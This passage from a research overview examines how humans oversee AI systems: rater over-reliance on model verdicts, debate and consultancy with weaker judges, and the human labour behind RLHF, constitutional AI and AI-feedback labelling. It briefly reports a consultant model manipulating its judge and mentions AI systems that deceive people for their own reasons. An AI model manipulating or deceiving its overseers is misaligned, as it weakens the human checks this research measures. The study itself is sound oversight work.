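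Jain and colleagues also tested which kinds of assistance help raters. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people, nine that each received a different kind of assistance and one that received none. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of these groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
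|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%. People who saw a wrong verdict with reasoning did worse than a coin flip between "accurate" and "inaccurate". This is over-reliance, which the researchers define as doing worse with assistance than without it on the items the model got wrong. They also found over-reliance when they showed a verdict with the model's confidence, but a verdict shown alone did not significantly reduce accuracy.

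Quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the model's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a model can find a relevant passage even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it.

When raters saw only quotations, the model searched for passages and chose which to show. The raters still had to decide what the sentence claimed, whether the source was reliable and whether the passage supported the claim. When they also saw the model's reasoning, the model had already split the sentence into claims and proposed an answer for each. It had therefore done some of the interpretation as well as the evaluation, and raters tended to accept both.

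One group saw a simple form of debate, in which the model argued for "accurate" in one column of text and "inaccurate" in another. These raters did not over-rely on the model, but they were no more accurate (64.9%) than people without assistance. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display. This was a weak test of debate because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

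In this task, AI assistance improved the quality of human judgement, but every kind of assistance made raters slower. They took longest when they saw only search results, probably because they read them closely. Across the ten groups, raters completed about 14 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first wave, though they were also working on harder sentences.

The researchers then collected more ratings with quotations so they could take the majority rating for each sentence. The majority was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy with routing to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

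A third wave of experiments supports that explanation. Individual raters without assistance were correct on 82.7% of all the sentences in this wave, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing to unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding quotations made no significant difference. On the low-confidence sentences, showing raters the full output with the model's confidence reduced their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The benefit of assistance therefore depended on the raters' skill, which a single round of testing would not have shown.

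Paying raters for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance on the model. In one version, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without assistance, this incentive raised accuracy on sentences the model had judged wrongly from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still followed the model when it was wrong.

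The follow-up studies found the same pattern with other kinds of assistance. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on 191 questions where the model's confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's suggestion was correct, but by only 5.3 points where the suggestion was wrong, which was not statistically significant. So people improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions and rarely by catching mistakes.

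Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from the model in random order, without its confidence in them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. People became more accurate on items that the model alone had answered correctly, but their accuracy on items it had answered wrongly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the model's first choice was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, people seldom picked the right one. In the dataset about lies, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they chose a listed answer.

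A drop in one dataset bears directly on safety. Without assistance, people correctly identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, but with candidate answers they identified 81.2%. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so assistance may not have caused the whole difference. In two of the factual datasets, the assistant also could not search the web, while the comparison model could.

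### Splitting the task into parts

Both follow-ups also tried to use people only for the parts of a question that were difficult for the model. The model divides a question into subtasks, answers those it is confident about, leaves the rest to a person, and then combines the answers. In iterated amplification, by contrast, a person divides the question and combines the answers.

The results depended on whether the model split the question sensibly. Xu and colleagues found gains of 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches, but no gain on three datasets about deception. They suggest that the model's subtasks were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. If so, the model had already made the main interpretive judgement, and got it wrong, before people answered the questions they were given.

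The person may also have very little left to do. On a dataset of cultural knowledge, Shi and colleagues found that the model filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of sessions it left no blanks, so people mainly reviewed its answers. Overall accuracy with this method was 64.5%, two percentage points higher than without assistance. But on questions that the comparison model, Gemini, got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

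### Experiments without human judges

These experiments needed hundreds of paid participants. Many other scalable oversight experiments replace the human judge with a proxy, usually a weaker model, so researchers can run thousands of debates and repeat them with different models.

Elasky and colleagues used five pairs of models to test a version of debate with a single critic. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this setup with consultancy, which has the proposer but no critic. A program can check each solution, which shows when the judge is wrong.

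Debate helped in three of the five pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who always approves scores poorly. In the three pairs where debate helped, it raised this score by 14 to 16 points with the main set of instructions, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

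Debate succeeded only in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had commented, and they summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. This looks similar to the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found in people, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

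Experiments like this can show whether a scheme gives the judge useful information and which parts of the scheme are unnecessary. For example, Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. If the same holds for human judges, they could read much shorter transcripts, but this would need to be tested.

Proxy judges provide much less evidence about human labour. A model's running time does not show how long a person would need to check the same argument, and the practice effects in the Gemini study would not appear in a model whose weights stay fixed between trials. Researchers also cannot assume that people and models respond to arguments in the same way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference in its title.

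The choice of tasks also removes the work of deciding what "correct" means, which raters have to do for a word like "helpful". Elasky and colleagues deliberately chose problems with answers that a program can verify, such as a puzzle with one right grid, and say it remains unknown whether their findings apply to less clear-cut work.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show that even a judge's accuracy can be misleading. In their deliberately useless scheme, an AI system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without evaluating any answers.

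One proposal is to measure how much better a system does by arguing for the true answer instead of a false one. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a system argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 after a system argues for that. The score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers the same probability, so the score is zero.

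In a small test of 100 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, debate scored highest on this measure. Consultancy scored lower than the judge answering alone, apparently because the adviser could manipulate the judge in conversation. The researchers limit that conclusion to this judge model. Their method also relies on current models obeying instructions to argue for false answers, and a system that deceives people for its own reasons may behave differently.

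Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, examined how the success of oversight changes as the gap between overseer and AI system grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, the study used four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. It measured the gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. At a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. An Elo gap measures how much weaker the overseer is, not how many hours of human work could make up the difference.

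### A few interventions compared with many

People can also intervene while an AI system works, instead of judging its output at the end. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared different amounts of intervention in a system that turns a research idea into a paper in 23 stages, from the literature search to checking citations. They ran the system on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes and scored the papers from 1 to 10, accepting those that scored at least 5.

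| Mode | Where guidance or approval enters | Valid papers out of 10 | Mean score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final review | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final review | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
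| CoPilot | Six important decisions before and after the experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | The end of every phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot produced the best papers, with far fewer interventions than Step-by-Step. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed judgements are better than approval at every stage, because approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information".

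People probably did not make these interventions as the system ran. In the main text, Liu and colleagues don't report the number of participants or their working times. They also write that each mode received "the same payload" at the stages it covered, which suggests the guidance was prepared in advance. The experiment therefore shows how the system responds to guidance at different points, but not how long a person would need to understand the work and produce that guidance, or how often the guidance would be wrong.

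The number of interventions is also unclear. The results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. The table's figures support a strong contrast between few judgements and many, but by the text's figures CoPilot used about two-thirds as many interventions as Step-by-Step.

Ten topics are too few for a precise ranking. CoPilot produced seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step five, and single runs vary a lot. In a separate test, the researchers ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best paper, which gave a mean score of 5.62, against 4.03 for a single run. They caution against comparing the two figures directly, but the difference is larger than any mode's lead over a single Full-Auto run, except CoPilot's. CoPilot led by more than three points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

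The content of an intervention seems to matter as much as its position. For one topic, the system had to compare methods of cross-validation, a way of testing a model on data held back from training. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods produced results of zero, and the system wrote a complete paper about them. Its automatic check for invented numbers found nothing wrong, because the zeros were real measurements. The CoPilot guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, which only someone who understood the purpose of the experiment could have written. With this guidance, the next paper contained a real comparison.

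Guidance before and after the experiment fixed different problems. For another topic, early guidance cut a plan from 240 experimental conditions to a feasible 60. Later guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its results, but could not supply evidence that the experiment had failed to produce. Early guidance alone and later guidance alone each used three of CoPilot's six decision points, and neither scored close to CoPilot.

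## How much human feedback training runs record

Several developers have published counts of the human feedback used to train a model. The amount of human judgement these counts imply depends on the unit. In Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI experiments, people made 43% of the comparisons in the training data but none of those about harm. If each comparison took a person a minute and a model a second, people accounted for about 98% of the time spent comparing.

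These counts come from research papers published between 2017 and 2025, and none covers a leading model of 2026. Bai and colleagues write that RLHF labels often stay private. They think even public labels reveal little about the goals a model is learning, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of choices.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do repeated backflips using 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. They used 800 comparisons to train another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train a system to keep level with other cars in a racing game. On standard tasks, people made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game.

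People comparing two clips could choose either one, say they were equally good, or say they could not compare them. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so 900 comparisons carry at most 1,800 bits. With only the first two answers available, the maximum would be 900 bits. Neither figure includes the information in the instructions people worked from.

The researchers made the comparisons for the backflip themselves. They already knew what they wanted to see, so nobody had to interpret a written task. For most of the standard tasks, contractors made the comparisons from instructions of a sentence or two. A single phrase in those instructions could matter without changing the number of labels. For example, the instructions for a simulated robot called Ant told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their comparisons trained it better than artificial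 comparisons computed from the task's true score.

The timing of the labels also matters. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people judge behaviour that did not exist at the start.

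The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels of this kind took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing labelling further would bring diminishing returns. That is plausible for clips of one or two seconds, but it is a poor guide to the cost of judging a long answer or a large program.

### What one ranking contains

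*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

| Stage of training | Prompts | What contractors supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written answers | 12,725 | A demonstration of a good answer |
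| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

Ranking four answers settles 6 pairs, and ranking nine settles 36, so the 33,207 prompts produce between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs overlap, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also settles A against C. Ignoring ties, an ordering of four answers carries log₂(4!) bits, or about 4.6, and an ordering of nine carries log₂(9!), or about 18.5. The whole set therefore carries between 152,000 and 613,000 bits.

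When the researchers shuffled all the overlapping pairs together as if they were separate judgements, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training data too closely to predict new choices well. It predicted better when they treated each ranking as one unit.

There are also more demonstrations than tasks people thought up, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction from a contractor by attaching different sets of worked examples to it.

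A label count also doesn't show which criteria contractors were told to prioritize. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because this was what the researchers "really care about". Contractors could therefore rank an answer highest for training and lower in the evaluation without changing their opinion of it.

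Early in the project, contractors also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the answer. They relied instead on narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. The researchers did some of the interpretation themselves when they chose these questions.

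The number of labels leaves out a lot of interpretation by the contractors, as well as OpenAI's work to select and guide them. The contractors had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone and skip prompts that were too unclear. They marked about 8% of the prompts in the ranking data as ambiguous. OpenAI screened and trained the contractors, revised their instructions during the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

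### A ledger for constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". This is accurate for the labels used to train the model to be harmless, but the full process used much more human work, as the following ledger shows.

| Entry | Count | Who supplied it | Human hours (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for revising and comparing answers | 32 | Researchers | 64 |
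| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | Crowdworkers | 708 |
| Further prompts of the same kind | 140,335 | A model | 0 |
| Critiques, each followed by a rewrite | 731,324 | A model | 0 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | Crowdworkers | 2,255 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 | A model | 0 |
| Comparisons to evaluate the trained models | 18,409 | Crowdworkers | 307 |

The counts come from the paper or from simple arithmetic on its figures. The researchers describe the number of principles as "of order ten", but they wrote 16 for revising answers and 16 for comparing them. The model produced four critiques and four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts. The evaluation used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models, some of which the researchers had trained on human labels as a benchmark.

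The hours are an illustration based on assumed times of one minute for each prompt or comparison and two hours for each principle. They total about 3,330, with two-thirds spent on the helpfulness comparisons and about 2% on the principles.

The human share of the judging depends on which judgements go into the count.

| What the count includes | Human share |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparisons used in training | 0% |
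| All comparisons, plus each critique by the model | 14% |
| All comparisons used in training | 43% |
| All comparisons used in training and evaluation | 46% |
| Time spent on those comparisons, at one minute for a person and one second for a model | 98% |

The 14% figure depends on counting a model's critique as a judgement, which seems fair because the model had to say what was wrong with an answer. But the researchers found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that skipping them made little difference to the result for large models. Hundreds of thousands of those judgements may therefore have contributed very little.

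The 98% figure depends on an assumed pace, and measured paces vary so widely that a label count alone is a poor guide to working time. The 2017 contractors took about four seconds to compare two clips. At that speed, the helpfulness comparisons would take 150 hours. The unassisted fact-checkers in the Gemini study completed 25 ratings an hour, which would give 5,400 hours. Four seconds is far too short to read two chatbot answers, so the true figure is probably much closer to 5,400 hours.

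By the ledger's counts, people made 135,296 comparisons for training, and AI feedback supplied another 182,831 on harmlessness. Without AI feedback, people would have had to make all 318,127, so it cut the number of human comparisons by 57%. At one minute each, the comparisons made by AI would have taken people about 3,050 hours.

Some of the researchers' judgements fit no row. After too much training, the model began telling people who sent it harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers considered this a fault and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that the model was too sure of its labels when it reasoned step by step, and got better results by limiting its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They based such choices partly on their own impression of the outputs.

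In earlier work, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless of two answers, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human harm labels had learned from choices made under the old instruction, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that judging it under the new one probably lowered its score. The change of instruction, as well as the quality of the labels, may therefore partly explain the lead of the model trained on AI labels.

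### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained two versions of a small language model on the same sets of answer pairs, one using the original human choices and the other using choices made by a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then compared both versions' answers with those of a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

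| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two versions directly. Both versions wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for their summaries over the baseline's to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

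The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. For the summaries, adding AI labels to human labels was no better than using human labels alone.

This experiment still used human judgement to choose instructions for the AI labeller and to carry out the final evaluation. The researchers tested different wordings of the instructions on 3,000 to 4,000 existing human comparisons for each task and kept the wording that agreed with people most often. On summaries, the best instructions reached 78% agreement, compared with 70% for a version with eight worked examples. In the final evaluation, three people judged each case, giving about 18,000 ratings in all.

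People's final ratings of the systems did not follow the accuracy of the reward models. A reward model trained on AI labels predicted unseen human choices between summaries 74% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on human labels, but people liked the two resulting systems equally. In a separate test of two sets of instructions for the AI labeller, the reward model that predicted human choices better led to the worse system. Checking the AI labels themselves would have been a better guide in that test, because the instructions whose labels agreed with people more often (78%, against 76%) led to the better system.

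A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), identifies two main questions about AI feedback: how closely the model's choices match people's, and how the model's biases affect what the trained system learns. PaLM 2 L had an obvious bias related to the order of its options. When the researchers swapped two summaries, it still chose the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest model they tested did so in 56%. The researchers therefore asked PaLM 2 L about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

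### Asking people only about the hard cases

Developers can also combine AI labels with human labels for selected items. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 by showing people the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for mistakes in labels that a model has already produced. The method has five steps.

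1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, using a description of the task and principles supplied by the user.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores both answers in each pair.
3. The method sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. Strong support suggests that the label is right, while weak support or disagreement suggests a hard case or a mistake.
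4. People label some of the suspect pairs. Where the reward model disagrees most strongly, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trusted AI labels, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested it on two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. On the conversations, human labels for 6% of the data raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The improvement depended heavily on which items people labelled, as the same number of human labels on randomly chosen conversations brought less than a fifteenth of it.

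Human labels were also necessary. Over five rounds without them, agreement stayed between about 73% and 76% on both datasets. The reward model could reproduce GPT-4o's existing judgements about people's preferences but could not correct GPT-4o's errors.

This result looks much better than those of the routing experiments with human judges, where a model's confidence rarely identified the items that people could correct. Part of the reason may be that RLTHF aims to reproduce human preferences, so a human label is correct by definition, whereas in the routing experiments an answer could be false even if most people gave it.

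The 6% is also a share of labels, not of working time. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the experiment does not show how long people take to label pairs selected for difficulty. If a hard pair takes four times as long as an average one, 6% of the labels account for 24% of the original working time. The user must also write the principles, and people check a sample of GPT-4o's easy labels, under 0.1% of the data, to see whether it has understood the task at all.

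Xu and colleagues report that models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on the full set of human labels. They attribute this to noise and bias in the human labels, which their method partly filters out. The judge in this comparison was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the conversations, it preferred the RLTHF model's answers to a baseline's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the model trained on all the human labels. Because no humans judged the answers, it is hard to tell whether the method removed errors or human preferences that Claude's judgements don't reflect.

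### Rubrics as stored judgement

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first used AI feedback to replace preference labels and have since extended it to rubric-based rewards. These rewards allow reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program cannot verify.

HealthBench evaluates answers with rubrics. Doctors put their judgement into these beforehand, so a model can score new answers without consulting them again. This reuse makes the human time per grade very small. If a doctor spends ten minutes writing one criterion and a model applies it to 1,000 answers, the doctor has spent 0.6 seconds per answer. With a million answers, the figure would be 0.6 milliseconds, although the doctor would have thought just as carefully about the criterion.

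Dividing the doctor's time by the number of grades therefore makes human judgement look negligible, even though the criterion may decide every grade. It also hides the risk that a mistake in one criterion affects every answer it applies to.

The more fully a rubric specifies what counts as good, the more human judgement it records. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues had a model score summaries from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect"), using almost the shortest rubric possible. The instructions did not say what makes a summary good, so the model had to supply nearly all of the standard itself.

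OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT contractors specified much more. In the final evaluation, contractors were usually to prefer a more truthful and harmless answer to a more helpful one. The exception was when the more helpful answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

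Even this rule doesn't settle what "slightly" and "much" mean for a particular answer. A contractor who applies the rule decides that each time, but if a model applies it, the model decides whatever the rule's writers left open. So a rubric contains the judgements its writers thought to make, but not those that arise only when somebody reads an unexpected answer.

### Whether AI feedback removes human judgement or moves it

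The best evidence that AI feedback removes human judgement is that it works without human labels for the quality being trained. In the constitutional AI experiments, no person chose between the answers in the 182,831 pairs, and the model was at least as harmless as one trained on human choices. Lee and colleagues also found that AI feedback did at least as well as human feedback on harmlessness, and they found no significant difference between the two on their other two tasks.

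In one helpfulness experiment, they used the same version of a model as both the starting point for training and the grader. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. The grader's instructions were only a few sentences long, so the improvement is hard to attribute to human judgement stored in a detailed rubric.

The principles may also matter less than their prominence suggests. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles to revise answers did not improve harmlessness scores. A few general statements seem to have been enough, presumably because the model had already learned from its training data what people usually consider harmful. The researchers also expected that developers could eventually train models to be helpful without human feedback, but did not test this.

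One could argue that the judgement has only moved, because people still did some of the work. Researchers wrote 16 principles for comparing answers, each used for an average of about 11,400 AI labels, and rewrote principles when they disliked the outcome. Lee and colleagues used human comparisons to choose the AI labeller's instructions, and a limited test suggested that better instructions led to a better system. People then decided whether both methods had worked. The models that did the labelling had also learned from human writing, and in some cases from human feedback.

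The RLTHF results support this view most directly. When users have preferences that a general model does not already reflect, repeated AI labelling cannot supply them. The method can work with few human labels, but it stops improving without them. AI feedback may therefore replace human judgement well for widely shared standards, such as not helping someone break into a neighbour's wifi, but poorly for standards specific to a company, a profession or a group of users. The experiments covered too few tasks to establish where the boundary between these kinds of standards lies.

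InstructGPT used human labels, but it also had written rules, researchers who revised them, and people who evaluated the result. These forms of judgement existed before AI feedback, so it is not quite right to say that judgement "moved" to them. With AI feedback, people no longer read the individual cases or make the small interpretive decisions that each label requires. Rules and validation checks do not recreate those decisions, most of which no longer involve a person.

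The records fit this reading, since AI feedback more than halved the number of human comparisons used in training and left the other human contributions in place. Those contributions now matter more, because errors in them spread further and fewer people read the outputs and might notice. Bai and colleagues warn that, by reducing the need for human feedback, their method makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

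## What annotators do when they make one judgement

A preference label records which of two answers a person chose, and sometimes how strongly they preferred it, but not how they understood the instructions, which qualities they weighed, or whether they would make the same choice the next day. These unrecorded factors seem to vary a lot. At Anthropic in 2022, researchers and crowdworkers picked the same answer only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

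### From the instructions to the click

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the task behind that figure. A crowdworker asks a model for help with something, such as editing a document, and the model returns two responses. The crowdworker picks the more helpful and honest one, marks how strong the preference is and continues the conversation. A typical conversation contains about four comparisons.

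The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" means, but told them that lying isn't helpful. They chose their main crowdworkers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well.

The researchers wrote an example to test their reward models that shows what a rater has to weigh. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have looked it up and gives a fluent explanation, but wrongly says there are 270 electors in all. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The researchers considered the first answer better, but the reward models, trained on crowdworkers' choices, strongly preferred the second.

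A rater who knows the number of electors may choose differently from one who judges by tone and detail. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work.

Raters who give a single overall preference also have to decide how much each quality matters, and each person may weigh helpfulness against safety differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.5% when they judged safety separately, but only 61.7% when they gave an overall preference.

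The Anthropic researchers discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker marked the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally. A rater who carefully compared two nearly equal answers therefore did at least as much work as anyone else but added no label to the dataset.

### Criteria that change during grading

Raters may not know their own criteria until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners grading a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad, and a tool used their grades to choose automatic checks for the remaining outputs.

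Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

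People could also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted "#Nike" ignored altogether, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the symbol. The tool wrote the same check for both, which only looked for the hashtag character, so it matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out the criteria by grading. They doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. The study is too small to establish this, and some participants stopped after ten grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes but raises the possibility that people are just reacting to the outputs in front of them, rather than changing their criteria. Either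 way, a person may apply different standards in their first and fiftieth grades. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, which took work but added no labels.

These practitioners could set their own criteria, whereas paid annotators usually apply someone else's. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF resembles both survey research and content moderation. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into a single signal. Developers therefore make some of the interpretive judgements themselves and can discard some of those the raters make.

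Shared rules can produce high agreement if people put enough work into them. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled the human values expressed in Anthropic's preference data. After several rounds of discussion and practice with a shared list of definitions, they each labelled the same 200 items and reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Identifying a value is a different task from choosing the better answer, so this does not show that crowdworkers could reach the same level. But it does show that annotators may do a lot of interpretation before they produce any labels that count.

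### Who agreed with whom

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) contrasts 63% agreement among annotators at Anthropic with 76% at OpenAI. Anthropic's figure is actually the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 examples. The paper attributes the 76% to the InstructGPT paper, but since it misdescribes Anthropic's figure, it may misdescribe OpenAI's too. If it is right about OpenAI, only the 76% measures how often annotators agreed with one another.

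The two companies also selected raters differently. OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Anthropic did not filter by agreement. A higher agreement rate at OpenAI could therefore partly reflect how it chose raters rather than more accurate labels.

Bai and colleagues suspect that their 320 examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. On these examples, the largest reward model still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. It had learned from the crowdworkers' choices, and perhaps combining many people's choices removed some of their individual errors.

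Other papers make different comparisons. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares two groups of people with an AI labeller, mainly GPT-4, on 209 pairs of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses weighted kappa to measure agreement in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Like alpha, weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it treats near misses as partial agreement.

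| Data | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| InstructGPT, according to Lodoen and Orchard | Annotators with one another | 76% |
| 209 pairs, with "same" as a third option | Trained in-house annotators with AI labels | 64% |
| The same 209 pairs | Annotators hired from the public with AI labels | 44% |
| MultiPref, 10,000 pairs | Four annotators per pair | Kappa 0.268 |
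| HelpSteer2, 12,000 pairs | Three to five annotators per pair | Kappa 0.389 |

For a choice between two equally common options, 63% agreement is a kappa of 0.26 and 76% is a kappa of 0.52. MultiPref's annotators therefore seem to have agreed about as well as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, although weighting makes the comparison inexact. The 20-point difference between in-house and public annotators is also hard to interpret, because training may have made people better judges or just made their judgements more like GPT-4's.

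### How much information a label carries

An agreement rate can be converted into an amount of information, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each of the two options is equally likely to be it. Two raters each choose correctly with probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

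A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

A label that is always right carries one bit. A less reliable label carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Agreement rate, A | Accuracy of each rater, p | Remaining uncertainty, H(p) | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75.5% | 0.80 bits | 0.20 bits |
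| 76% | 86.1% | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |

On these assumptions, a label from the second group carries about twice as much information as one from the first, though each counts as one label.

The calculation does not really fit Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, because the two groups may not be equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be right 63% of the time, and each of their labels would carry only 0.05 bits, a quarter of what the calculation gives. The raters' errors may also not be independent. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

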